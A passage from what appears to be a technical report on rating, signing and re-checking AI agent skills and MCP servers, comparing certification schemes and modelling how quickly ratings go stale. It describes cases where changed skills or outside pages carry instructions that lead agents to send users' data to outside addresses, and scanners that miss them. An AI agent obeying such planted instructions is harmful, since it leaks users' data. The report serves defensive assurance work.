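  "withdrawals": "notice page of Example Auditors, under EA-0142"
}
```

The real record would contain all 64 characters of the digest, and a program should compare all of them. Four characters help a person spot an accidental mismatch, but they allow only 65,536 combinations, so an attacker could quickly produce a harmful file set whose digest began with the same four.

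The user who installs the changed files on 12 March can tell from the digest that the notice describes different files, which they could not have known from "Pass, 1 March" alone.

The notice remains true whatever happens after 1 March, and a user harmed through an unexamined library cannot say that the auditor vouched for it. Some auditors will object that the notice sounds grudging and that a competitor's "Verified safe" badge will attract more users, which is a real commercial disadvantage.

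### The same skill with an outside page

Suppose that version 1.5.0 tells the agent to read a style guide on the website of Acme, the skill's publisher, before it lays out each report. The files contain no harmful instruction, but Acme can rewrite the guide at any time. The notice has to say so where people will see it:

> On 2 April 2026, Example Auditors used ScanTool 3.2 and one human reviewer to check the files of report-formatter 1.5.0 (digest a07d…) and found nothing that sends the user's data to an outside address. The skill makes the agent follow a style guide on Acme's website, which Acme can change at any time. This result does not cover the style guide, the skill's libraries or the skill's behaviour in use. It expires on 2 May, or earlier if Example Auditors withdraw it on their notice page.

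In the record, one entry changes from a single value to a description of the source:

```json
"linksToLiveContent": {
  "status": "found",
  "source": "style guide on Acme's website",
  "coveredByResult": false,
  "copyRead": {
    "date": "2026-04-02",
    "sha256": "91bc...",
    "result": "not found"
  }
}
```

The auditor read the guide on 2 April and found nothing wrong. That observation is worth keeping, because an investigator could later use the digest to show that the page had changed. But it should go in the entry for the outside page, with its own date. If the auditor merged it into the main result, a program would apply "not found" to later text that nobody has read.

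A program can act on this difference. For example, an organisation might let its agents use any component whose record shows no live content, and ask a person to decide about the rest. If there were only a notice, someone would have to read every sentence to sort the components.

### What a signature proves

Anyone could copy the record for report-formatter and replace "found" with "not found", or put Example Auditors' name on a check that never took place. A digital signature prevents both. in-toto is an open framework for signed claims about how people produce software, and its format suits ratings because it ties each claim to a digest. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts:

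- a marker that identifies the format;
- the subject, which lists one or more files or packages with their digests;
- the predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim;
- the predicate, which contains the claim itself.

For report-formatter, the digest goes into the subject and the rest of the record into the predicate. The auditor then signs the whole statement. The user's program checks the signature and compares the digest of the files on disk with the one in the subject.

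The comparison uses only digests, and the name in the subject is optional, so a renamed copy of the skill keeps its rating, but a changed file loses it even under the old name. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable builds, notes that one product can accumulate several such statements over time. Three auditors could each sign a separate claim about the digest beginning 5f2a without having to merge their results. If a statement lists digests made by several methods, a match on any one of them counts, so the user's program should accept only methods that are still secure.

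Signing used to require people to look after secret keys for years. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a free signing service, made this easier by tying short-lived keys to people's existing identities and recording the signatures in a public log. The PyPI page for version 2.0.11 of Cisco's scanner shows an in-toto statement signed this way, with a subject digest that begins 0275af93, and lists the GitHub workflow and commit that produced the package. Someone who downloads the scanner can confirm that Cisco's own release process published exactly those bytes, but the statement is not evidence that the scanner is good at finding malicious skills.

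A signed rating proves who made the claim, which bytes it covers and that nobody has altered its wording, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. *NovaFabric* (2026) makes this point about a scanner that removes passwords from records of agent runs. If a password sits somewhere the scanner's rules don't cover, the signed report is still valid even though the password remains. The report's completeness depends on the scanner, the version of its rules and the declared scope, so *NovaFabric* includes all three in the signed statement for readers to judge.

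Attackers have already published malicious software with genuine signatures. On 11 May 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026), someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 @tanstack packages to npm within six minutes, through a trusted publishing pipeline. Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, describes another npm worm, ChainDrop. Some of its packages had valid SLSA provenance, a signed record of how and where a build system produced them. The records were accurate because the authorised build system had made the packages, but a user would have been wrong to read "valid provenance" as "harmless". Li and colleagues add that for a skill, whose behaviour depends on how a model interprets prose, a signature verifies authorship but not intent.

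### A verification summary as a model for ratings

SLSA also defines a verification summary, which is closer to a rating than a build record is. A verifier states in the summary that it has checked a product and the evidence about it against a written policy, so users don't have to collect and assess the evidence themselves. The summary gives the product's digest, the verifier, the time, the policy and a result of PASSED or FAILED, and may list the evidence with a digest for each item. It can also include a digest of the policy, which would stop a verifier from quietly loosening the rules after the check. SLSA's example for version 1.1 of the specification adds the version numbers of the verifier's tools.

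The format guards against one kind of false issuer by requiring a user's program to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions, its own build service, but not for Google Cloud Deploy. On a skills registry, this rule would stop the registry from signing a verdict in the name of an outside auditor unless users had agreed to accept that pair.

The summary has two limits when used for agent components. SLSA's levels describe how carefully someone built a product, so PASSED at build level 3 doesn't mean anybody checked SKILL.md for harmful instructions. The summary also has no standard field for an expiry date or a withdrawal. An issuer may add fields, but programs must ignore any they don't recognise. If Example Auditors added an expiry date, an older program would ignore it and go on accepting the rating after 31 March. A new predicate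 type for component ratings, with a required expiry field, would be safer because a program that didn't support the type could not process the rating as a type it already supported. in-toto's maintainers accept proposals for new types.

*Preflight* shows that a program can enforce such a statement. The system signs each verdict as an in-toto statement, and a small separate program checks the signature, the digests, the lock file's hash, the certificate's freshness and the verdict before it lets the software run. Because the checker follows fixed rules, people can test it thoroughly. However, it enforces the issuer's definition of "clean", which in the five incident tests was based on a count of critical findings.

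### One score or separate findings

A single score is easy to sort and compare, but it can conceal the one result that matters to a particular user. *SkillTester* (2026) tests a skill in three groups: control of abnormal behaviour, respect for permission limits and protection of sensitive data. The score for each group is the percentage of tests passed, and the security score S is their plain average:

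S = (abnormal behaviour + permissions + sensitive data) / 3

A skill is labelled Pass if it scores 100, Caution if it scores at least 80 but below 100, and Risky if it scores lower. A skill that passes every test in the first two groups but only 40 per cent of those on sensitive data averages 80, so it is labelled Caution. Another skill that passes 75 per cent of the tests in each group is labelled Risky. Someone who works with medical records would probably prefer the second skill, because it fails far fewer of the data tests. *SkillTester* says that the score summarises how consistently a skill passes the checks and gives no extra weight to severe failures. The Pass label is well designed, though, because a skill must pass every test to get it, so a strong result in one group can't hide a failure in another.

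agentskill.sh's score of 60 has the opposite problem. According to agentskill.sh's *Security Dashboard*, the site warns users about scores below 50 and asks for explicit confirmation below 30. The skills-audit skill has a critical finding but scores 60, so neither safeguard applies. In this case the finding is a false alarm. Line 39 of the skill lists dangerous commands that an auditor should look for, and the scanner took the list for an instruction to run them. The user can discover this only because the page prints the line itself. With the score alone, a false alarm and a real critical flaw would look the same, and both would fall above the warning threshold.

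Similar false alarms may explain some of the lowest scores on the site. The dashboard's list of low-security skills includes several with names such as security-scanner and permission-creep-scanner, each with a score of 0 and more than one critical finding. Security tools have to describe the patterns they search for, and those descriptions may trigger the findings. Some of these skills may still be dangerous, but a reader could tell only from the separate findings.

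Separate findings leave users to decide which ones matter. A reasonable compromise is to publish each finding with the property it concerns and the supporting evidence and, if the page needs one overall label, to use the most serious confirmed result instead of an average. Where checkers examine different things, as the ClawHub scanners do, their results should stay separate. ClawHub's audit of a scanning helper states that "63/63 vendors flagged this skill as clean", which shows only that antivirus engines recognised nothing, however many of them agree.

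### How people read the label

A short label can give a different impression from the full record. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentaudit-skill* (2026) shows "Pass" and "Safe" beside the tags REMOTE_CODE_EXECUTION and DATA_EXFILTRATION. According to the full analysis, the skill installs itself by downloading and running a script from its author's repository, and it uploads audit reports to a public registry. Gen evidently considered both acceptable for this tool. A user who notices only "Safe" won't learn that reports leave the machine, while one who notices only the tags may think the skill steals data. The tags also have no fixed meaning. EXTERNAL_DOWNLOADS introduces a statement that the tool downloads outside content in this analysis, but a statement that there are no downloads in the analysis of ai-agents. Gen was still using the format in October, when Gen Agent Trust Hub's *audit* (2026)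 combined "Pass" and "Safe" with a tag for indirect prompt injection, the risk that outside text could steer the agent.

npm has a similar difficulty with a symbol. A green check mark beside a package's version means that its maker published it with provenance, as npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains, and the details appear only after a click. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee a package free of malicious code, but that warning is on a documentation page, while the check mark is on the package's own page.

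There is little direct evidence on how people understand ratings of agent components. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (2025) includes studies of browser warnings, website certificates and privacy indicators for mobile apps. These are useful precedents, but the results may not apply to a badge on a registry page, which is easier to ignore than a browser warning that interrupts the user.

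The closest evidence on skills is *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), which asked eleven students, before and after a lesson, how they would assess a skill. At first, most relied on habits from ordinary software. Five would have checked whether the skill requested more access than it needed, and others would have looked at its source or at whether someone else had reviewed it. After the lesson, six said that an audit must cover how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs, and one pointed out that harmless code can come with dangerous instructions. Eleven students in one class can't represent all users, and the lesson didn't test labels, but their first answers suggest that someone used to ordinary software could take Gen's NO_CODE tag to mean "can't do anything", which is false for a skill.

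Li and colleagues advise marketplace operators to be explicit about what a review establishes, since a catalogue that presents scanned skills as vetted "asserts more than a scan supports". This advice is most useful when applied to the label itself, because a user in a hurry may read only the result that Vercel's installer shows before installation. An auditor can fit "1.4.2: no data-sending found, 1 March; libraries not examined" there. This is longer than "Pass", but it gives the version, the property, the date and the most important gap, and it can link to the full record. Before adopting such a label, a registry could show it to a few dozen users and ask whether it covers next week's version. If many say yes, the wording needs more work.

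## How established certification schemes treat a product that changes

The notice for report-formatter 1.4.2 has an expiry date and a place for withdrawals, but nobody has to act when the author changes the files. In that respect it is still a one-time verdict. Continuing assurance also requires someone to re-check the product and withdraw the rating when it no longer holds.

Certification schemes for smart cards, cloud services and medical devices already have written rules for products that change after assessment. The rules cover what the assessor vouches for, how long the result stays valid, which changes matter and who has to report them.

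### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of technology products such as passport chips and payment terminals. The maker sets out the product's security claims in a document called a security target. An independent laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The certificate applies to a named version in the configuration the laboratory evaluated. For example, if the laboratory tested a firewall with remote administration switched off, a customer who switches it on is running the certified version outside its certified configuration.

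These certificates once lasted until someone withdrew them. In 2019 the scheme's development board, the CCDB, decided to limit the validity of certificates that member countries recognise. According to the Japanese edition of the scheme's validity procedure, the reason is that attackers learn new methods, so a certificate is technically valid only at the time of issue. Under CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021), a product that passes a fresh assessment normally gets another five years.

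CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes three procedures for the time after a certificate is issued:

- Maintenance adds a changed version to the existing certificate if the change is minor.
- Re-evaluation leads to a new certificate if the change is major.
- Re-assessment tests an unchanged product against attacks that have appeared since the first evaluation.

To maintain a certificate, the developer lists each change and identifies the evidence it affects, including the design documents, tests, user guidance and vulnerability analysis. The developer records this in an impact analysis report, which the certification authority uses to decide whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that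 still apply.

A change's effect on assurance, not its size, determines whether it is major or minor. CCDB points out that a change to a very small part of a product can greatly affect assurance, while a widespread change may not affect it at all. The single line that made postmark-mcp copy users' e-mails would be a major change under this rule. Typical minor changes are corrections to a document's wording, or new hardware underneath the product if the interface between them stays the same. A change to the security claims is typically major. There is no fixed method for deciding, and a bug fix can be either.

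Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. Japan's certification body therefore asks developers to compare a new version with the one first certified as well as with the previous version, according to IPA.

Maintenance covers only the effect of the developer's changes, so a version added to the listing this month may never have been tested against an attack method discovered last year. Approved maintenance also doesn't extend the certificate's validity, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. The 2021 rules generally allow maintenance for up to two years after certification, but this may have changed, since the Swedish scheme now follows a February 2024 version of them, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

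The 2021 rules also include a useful safeguard against hiding poor results. If a product fails re-assessment, its sponsor can publish the report, which makes the lower level of resistance public. Otherwise, the certificate moves to the archive as no longer valid.

### Monitoring under the European scheme

The European Union has regulated Common Criteria certificates through a scheme called EUCC since 27 February 2025. The scheme limits a certificate to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. The holder promises that every product sold under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one. The holder must also stop advertising the certification if the certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it.

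*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025) added definitions of minor and major changes, which the original regulation lacked. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major one "may adversely impact" it, so doubtful cases count as major. Both definitions cover changes to the product's environment as well as to the product. A fix for an exploitable vulnerability is one example of a major change, because even a change that improves security can make the old test results unreliable.

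If every such fix had to wait for a laboratory, users would stay exposed in the meantime. The EUCC lets a maker have its patching procedure assessed in advance, with different rules for three kinds of patch:

| Patch | What the maker does within five working days | Can the maker release it before review? |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only parts outside the evaluated product | Reports it to the certification body | Yes; the certificate stays the same |
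| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | Yes |
| Fixes a confirmed critical vulnerability | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | Yes, while the laboratory works |

In the last case, users may run a version that no independent laboratory has finished evaluating. The regulation allows this, presumably because leaving a known critical vulnerability unpatched would be worse.

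The holder also has to watch for vulnerabilities, including those in known dependencies, and report any that probably affect the certificate. If such a vulnerability is serious enough to count against the certificate and has no remedy, the certification body withdraws the certificate. It can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or longer if the national authority approves. The holder then has to tell buyers why the certificate was suspended.

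Each year, national authorities check a sample of at least 4 per cent of certificates, which they choose by risk. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one check in five years (1 − 0.96⁵). Choosing by risk makes the chance higher for some products and lower for others, but a holder that conceals a problem could well go unchecked for all five years.

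### SOC 2 reports and the day after the period

Companies that run online services often can't offer a fixed version to certify, because they change their software every week. SOC 2, a type of audit report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), instead covers the company's controls, which are the procedures it uses to protect its systems and data. The report gives an accountant's opinion on these controls and is not, strictly speaking, a certificate.

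A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The company writes a description of its system for the auditor, which for a Type 2 report must include significant changes during the period.

A hypothetical company runs a remote MCP server, and one of its controls requires two engineers to approve each change to the server's code. Its Type 2 report covers 1 January to 30 June. The auditor picks 25 of the 600 changes made in that period, finds two approvals for each, and reports in August that the control worked.

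On 1 July the company drops the rule to release features faster. On 3 July a single engineer adds code that stores every customer's queries. A customer who reads the report in September finds a favourable opinion on a control that no longer exists. The report is still accurate, because the auditor's opinion covers only changes made from January to June. The company might also send the customer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since June, but the auditor hasn't checked that claim.

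Even within the period, if engineers had skipped the second approval on 5 per cent of changes, a random sample of 25 would include none of those changes about 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). A Type 1 report dated 30 June would be weaker evidence, since it could show that the company had the rule that day but not that engineers had followed it.

SOC 2 suits remote servers in one way, because its auditor can inspect how the company approves changes to code that outsiders never see. But the report doesn't identify the code that will handle the customer's next request.

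### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses machine learning. Ordinarily, a manufacturer has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works poorly for a model whose maker wants to retrain it regularly. A December 2022 law gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission.

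The FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

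For example, an approved plan for software that marks possible tumours on chest scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new scans from the same models of scanner. Before release, each new version must find at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set and correctly clear at least 85 per cent of the healthy scans. If a retrained version finds 93 per cent of the tumours but clears only 82 per cent of the healthy scans, the plan doesn't permit its release, even though it finds more tumours. The manufacturer also couldn't use the plan to extend the software to children's scans, however good the results, because the plan doesn't include that change.

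The authorisation has no fixed end date. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records, which the FDA can inspect. If a version departs from the plan and needs a new authorisation, selling it without one is illegal. That legal risk is a large part of why the FDA can let manufacturers test their own updates.

### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). A certificate lasts twelve months, and the holder needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds a certificate. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, also describes the testing as quarterly. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the matching requirements, such as third-party testing for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

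Schellman says an assessment starts with an agreement on which agents it will cover, typically the riskiest ones, and takes around four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba (2026), the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC also issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for agents. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test strictly, but a company that sells certification also has a reason to keep customers happy. Outsiders would need the test results to judge which reason matters more.

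Those results are mostly not public. UiPath, which sells automation software, reports testing across more than 2,000 risk scenarios, and ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. These figures measure the amount of testing, so the same announcement could describe an agent that passed all 5,835 tests or one that failed 300 before its maker repaired it. The announcements from UiPath and Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company, do not give the number of failures, although Fieldguide directs readers to its online trust centre for more information.

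The same two announcements don't define a change that would require a new test before the quarter ends. If a company replaced the model behind its agent the day after a test, customers could use the new combination for nearly three months before the next test. A customer can ask for the date of the latest test and the model version tested.

The scheme is still growing. In October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA had joined AIUC in a shared offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In November, the accounting software company BlackLine announced its AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

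| Scheme | What the assessor vouches for | How long | Changes that matter | Who reports them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria under EUCC | A named version in an evaluated configuration | Normally up to 5 years | Any that may reduce assurance | The certificate holder |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls | One date | None after that date | Nobody |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design and operation of controls | A stated past period | Significant ones during the period | The company, in its description |
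| FDA change plan | A device and a list of future changes | No fixed end | Significant ones outside the plan | The manufacturer, in a new submission |
| AIUC-1 | Agents within an agreed scope | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 | Not defined in the two announcements | Not stated there |

### Which rules work for a registry

All of these schemes assume that the assessor can identify the maker, that the number of releases is manageable and that someone pays for the assessment. Agent registries often meet none of these conditions. ClawHub alone has tens of thousands of listings, an author may be an account created last week, and a skill can change several times in a day. In the Paperclip case, the copied skills turned harmful nine days after the attacker created the repository, before an assessment of four to eight weeks would have finished.

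Tying a certificate to a specific version is the practice that carries over best to agent components. Under the EUCC, buyers mostly rely on the certificate holder's promise that the product they receive is identical to the certified one. With a skill, buyers don't need that promise because they can compare the digest of their copy with that of the certified version. A remote server can't be checked this way, so its rating has to rely on dated tests or on a SOC 2-style review of how the operator handles changes.

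Expiry dates also work for agent components, because a rating with an end date lapses without the cooperation of the component's author. Five years suits a passport chip that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but it is far too long for a skill that fetches a web page, because the page can change at any time.

Change classes are useful but need stricter definitions. Under Common Criteria, an editorial correction to a document is usually minor. In a skill, the document is what the agent follows, so an edit that looks like a correction can change what the agent does. Deleting the sentence "Ask the user before sending" would be a tiny edit with a large effect. A registry could use the following rules:

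- Treat a change as major if it affects text that the agent may read, a script, a permission, a dependency or an outside address.
- Treat a change as minor only if a program can confirm that it stays within limits set in advance, or if it affects only material that the agent never receives, such as the logo on the listing page.
- Compare each new version with the last one that had a full check, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed.

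The FDA's approach fits the second rule. Suppose report-formatter includes a file of exchange rates, with a currency code and a number on each line. The auditor could approve future updates to this file on condition that every code comes from a fixed list and no rate moves by more than 10 per cent in a day. The registry would run a program to check each update, and all other files would have to match their rated digests. These checks would prevent anyone from hiding an instruction in the file, though a wrong rate within the limit could still make a report inaccurate. Changes to ordinary instructions in SKILL.md can't be approved in advance this way, because no simple test can establish that a new paragraph is harmless.

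The duty to report transfers worst to a component registry. Certificate holders report problems because they have contracts, a reputation and customers to lose, and sometimes because the law requires it. An anonymous author who has added something harmful won't report it, and the worst penalty may be the loss of a free account. For the same reason, the registry can't rely on the author's own impact analysis to decide whether a change is minor. CCDB's rules are explicitly based on the authority having an appropriate level of trust in the developer. A registry has no grounds for such trust in a stranger, so it has to detect and classify changes itself.

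Grace periods don't suit agent components either. The EUCC gives a holder up to 30 days to propose a remedy when a product doesn't conform, and the Paperclip skills did their damage in 22 days. A registry should stop new installations first and hear the author's explanation afterwards. This will sometimes be unfair to an honest author whose skill raised a false alarm, but a short interruption is usually easier to repair than stolen passwords.

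At one hour for each listing, human assessors could check ClawHub's June catalogue of some 65,000 once with about 36 people a year of work, assuming 1,800 working hours each. A large company could pay for that but couldn't easily repeat it for every update, so sampling is more realistic. Four per cent of the catalogue, the EUCC's minimum share, would be about 2,600 listings a year, or 50 a week. If a registry drew them at random, it could also estimate how often its clean ratings are wrong across the whole catalogue.

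The older schemes fit some components much better than others. A bank's or software company's official MCP server has a known operator that can pay an auditor and sign a contract, so a customer can reasonably ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report and notice of major changes. AIUC-1 could cover an agent and the components the agent's maker supplies, if the agreed scope includes them. But if a customer then adds a skill from a public registry, the certificate's tests didn't cover that combination, and the customer needs a separate rating for the skill.

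## Keeping a rating current: re-checks, expiry and withdrawal

An issuer that can't count on authors to report their changes has to look for them itself. For each rating it has issued, that takes five steps:

1. Watch the component. Fetch its files, the outside pages it uses and any tool definitions, and compare their digests with those on the rating.
2. Re-check whatever has changed, using the current scanner and rules.
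3. Compare the new version with the last one that passed a full check, and read the lines that differ.
4. Issue a new rating for the new digest, or suspend the component's rating until the check is finished.
5. Tell the people who installed the component if the result affects them.

Suppose Example Auditors had done this for report-formatter. On 9 March their program finds that the digest has changed from one beginning 5f2a to one beginning e913, but the version number is the same. They compare the two sets of files and see that the new line tells the agent to send each report to an outside address. Their rating of 1 March, EA-0142, is still true because it describes the old files. They mark it as superseded, issue a second rating with the result "found" for the new digest, and ask the registry to stop showing the first rating beside the new files. They would withdraw EA-0142 only if they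 discovered that the old files were harmful too.

A rating's status should make these differences visible:

| Status | When the issuer sets it | What it means for the rated files |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The check is recent and nothing contradicts it | The result stands |
| Superseded | The author has published newer files | The result stands, but only for the old files |
| Suspended | The issuer has a serious doubt and is investigating | Unknown for now |
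| Expired | The end date has passed without a new check | Nobody has confirmed the result recently |
| Withdrawn | The issuer no longer stands by the result | Users should disregard the rating |

### Three reasons to check again

The most obvious reason to re-check a rating is a change in the component. In Badhe and Tiwari's test framework, an update must go through admission as a new skill does. The registry checks the update's origin, integrity, version history, dependencies and permissions, and whether its description still matches its behaviour, before the new version replaces the old one.

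Knowledge can also change while the files stay the same. Researchers may discover a new kind of attack, which is why Common Criteria has a procedure for re-assessing unchanged products. They may also discover a gap in a scanner. According to OpenClaw, version 0.2.1 of Tencent's A.I.G scanner can't inspect packaged Python bytecode, a compiled form of program code. Until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains such files before A.I.G runs. That covers only new submissions, so an issuer that had relied on A.I.G alone would also have to find and re-check every skill with bytecode that it had already rated. ClawHub is less exposed because ClawScan detects bytecode independently.

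Finally, the issuer may change its scoring method. Scout, in *We Rewrote the Security Scoring. Here's Why*, describes a skills marketplace that first gave each skill a label for malicious intent and another for danger. The danger label turned out to be nearly useless, because it marked skills as highly dangerous for running system commands, which most legitimate skills do. The replacement gives three scores from 0 to 100 and combines them:

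overall exposure = 1.0 × malicious intent + 0.01 × inherent capability + 0.05 × misuse surface

The last term reflects how easily an agent could do damage by accident. A powerful but honest file manager that deletes files without asking scores about 4.6. The second and third terms add at most 1 and 5 points, so no skill can score above 6 without a malicious finding. The old method could have rated the same file manager "high danger", so its rating can change even when its own files have not. The marketplace decided to re-audit its roughly 600 rated skills because the old records lacked the evidence and the judgement of intent that the new method needs. During such a changeover, two listings can have ratings from different methods.

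Scanning the same bytes again is useful only for the second and third reasons. If the files, the scanner and the scoring are all unchanged, a new scan mostly puts a newer date on old evidence. OpenClaw announced in February 2026 that VirusTotal would re-scan all active skills daily, to detect whether "a previously clean skill becomes malicious". A bundle stored on ClawHub can't acquire new code, since its bytes are fixed, but VirusTotal's information about those bytes can change, and so can an outside page that the skill uses. When a registry points to repositories instead, the files themselves can change, so its auditor must fetch them again for each re-scan to avoid examining an old copy.

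### How quickly ratings go out of date

Assume that an author updates a component at random moments, once in 60 days on average. The chance that no update arrives in the first t days after a check is e^(−t/60), so the chance that the rating no longer describes the current version is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/60)

For a 30-day-old rating, this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

| Age of the rating | Chance that a newer version exists |
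|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 95% |

skills.sh's *security-scan* (2026) shows a Pass that Gen issued on 17 February. On these assumptions, the chance that the skill had since changed would have reached 95 per cent by 16 August.

The 60-day average is an assumption, and the same average can produce different shares of outdated ratings. Suppose that half of all components change every 10 days on average and the other half every 110 days. The average of the two intervals is still 60 days, but about 59 per cent of 30-day-old ratings are out of date, because nearly all those in the fast-changing group are. The share is lower when authors release several fixes in one afternoon and then nothing for months, since a rating can go out of date only once.

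An issuer can choose an expiry date by solving the formula for time. To keep the chance that a newer version exists at or below 10 per cent, a rating would have to expire after 6.3 days (60 × ln(1/0.9)). That is sensible for a bare "Pass". If the rating includes a digest, users can detect changes to the files, so the issuer can set a later expiry date. The expiry date then mainly limits the risk from changes that the digest can't reveal, such as a newly discovered attack.

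Dates on a registry page can suggest that a rating is out of date, but they rarely prove it. The agentskill.sh page for the clawhub skill lists a score of 90 from a scan on 17 May 2026 and an update to the skill on 15 June. The 29-day gap is a reason to compare the files. The dates alone don't show whether the author changed the skill or someone only edited the listing.

### How long a harmful change can go unnoticed

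Now suppose that a scan runs every T days and that each scan catches a harmful change with probability s, whatever the earlier scans found. The change happens at a random moment between two scans, so the next scan comes T/2 days later on average. Catching the change takes 1/s scans on average, and each scan after the first adds T days. The mean delay is therefore:

T/2 + (1/s − 1) × T = T × (1/s − 1/2)

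As an example, Xiong and Zhang's language-model scanner had a sensitivity of about 0.61 for skills that needed human review, though its sensitivity for harmful updates could be quite different. At 0.61, the mean delay is 7 × (1/0.61 − 0.5), or about 8 days, with weekly scans and about 1.1 days with daily scans.

The formula seems to favour cheap, frequent scans. Static rules, with a sensitivity of about 0.22, would take about 4 days to detect a problem if they ran daily. That is half as long as the much better language-model scanner would take if it ran weekly. A registry might conclude that it can make up for a weak scanner by running it more often.

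Repeated scans of the same file aren't independent. A fixed rule that misses a harmful file once will miss it again. A language model's answers vary more, but if it has classified instructions as harmless once, it will probably do so again. The table compares independent scans with the opposite extreme, a scanner that always repeats its first answer. Both cases start with 100 harmful changes and a sensitivity of 0.61.

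| Scans so far | Still undetected, independent scans | Still undetected, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 15 | 39 |
| 4 | 2 | 39 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 39 |

The right-hand column has no mean delay because the scanner never finds 39 of the changes. Daily scans find the other 61 after an average of half a day instead of three and a half days, which is useful, but they don't find any additional changes.

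Real scanners fall somewhere between the two columns. The Paperclip skills of July 2026 kept their harmful guide for 22 days. If independent daily scans had each had a 61 per cent chance of catching it, the chance of 22 misses in a row would have been about one in a billion. Either nobody was re-scanning the changed files, or the scanners kept making the same mistake, or a scanner flagged the guide and nobody acted.

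Some systems also reuse stored verdicts, as ClawHub did when it looked up new skills in VirusTotal's database. It is unclear from OpenClaw's February announcement whether the daily re-scans did the same. If they did, a year of re-scans could return the same language-model analysis 365 times, although VirusTotal's antivirus engines might start to detect a malicious file during that year.

Re-scanning unchanged files makes more sense when the scanner has new rules or a new model, or when the re-scan uses a different kind of checker. Badhe and Tiwari tested two kinds, structural rules and a language-model check, on newly submitted skills. The rules alone admitted 52.9 per cent of the malicious skills, and the language-model check alone admitted 42.9 per cent. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have admitted about 23 per cent (0.529 × 0.429). They admitted 7.9 per cent,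 so each caught much of what the other missed.

This result probably overstates how well the combination works, because three of the six attack types targeted the package's structure and three targeted its meaning, so each checker had something to find. On real ClawHub skills, adding two scanners to the language-model scanner barely helped. The combined check also rejected 20 per cent of harmless skills. If it rejected harmless updates at the same rate, an honest author who published six a year would have about 1.2 of them wrongly refused.

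### What should set off a re-check

| Trigger | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | One full check per release | Live content, code on a remote server, new knowledge about old files |
| A schedule | One check per component per interval, mostly of unchanged files | Changes that come and go between checks; anything the scanner can't recognise |
| A change in fetched content | One download and one digest per address, plus time spent on harmless edits | Pages that show auditors something different; new server code behind the same tool definitions |
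| A change of owner | Very little, if the registry reports transfers | Stolen accounts, and owners who turn hostile |

Checking each release takes far fewer scans than rescanning every component daily. If each component were updated once every 60 days, ClawHub's 65,000 or so listings would produce about 1,080 new versions a day, compared with 65,000 daily scans. The real number is probably higher, since OpenClaw wrote in June that it was running the full set of checks on thousands of publications every day, which would include new skills. A registry that points to repositories may have no releases, so an auditor has to treat every commit that changes the component as a release.

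Computing a digest takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a language-model review. An issuer can therefore fetch every component and every outside page each day, compare digests, and run the full check only on those whose digests have changed.

A change of owner deserves a check even if no file changes, because the new owner takes over a reputation that someone else earned. According to a copy of ClawHub's moderator instructions hosted by Tessl, transferring a package changes its owner but preserves its statistics, releases and history. The listing therefore looks as well established to users as before.

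A re-check triggered by a change of owner does not run when an attacker publishes through the existing owner's account. On 4 August 2026 a worm, a program that copies itself, was spreading through npm. OSV's *MAL-2026-11726* (2026) records that it obtained a maintainer's publishing token, a kind of password for uploading packages, and used it to republish @or-sdk/sku-builder with malicious code. The registered owner did not change, but a check of every release would at least have examined the new version.

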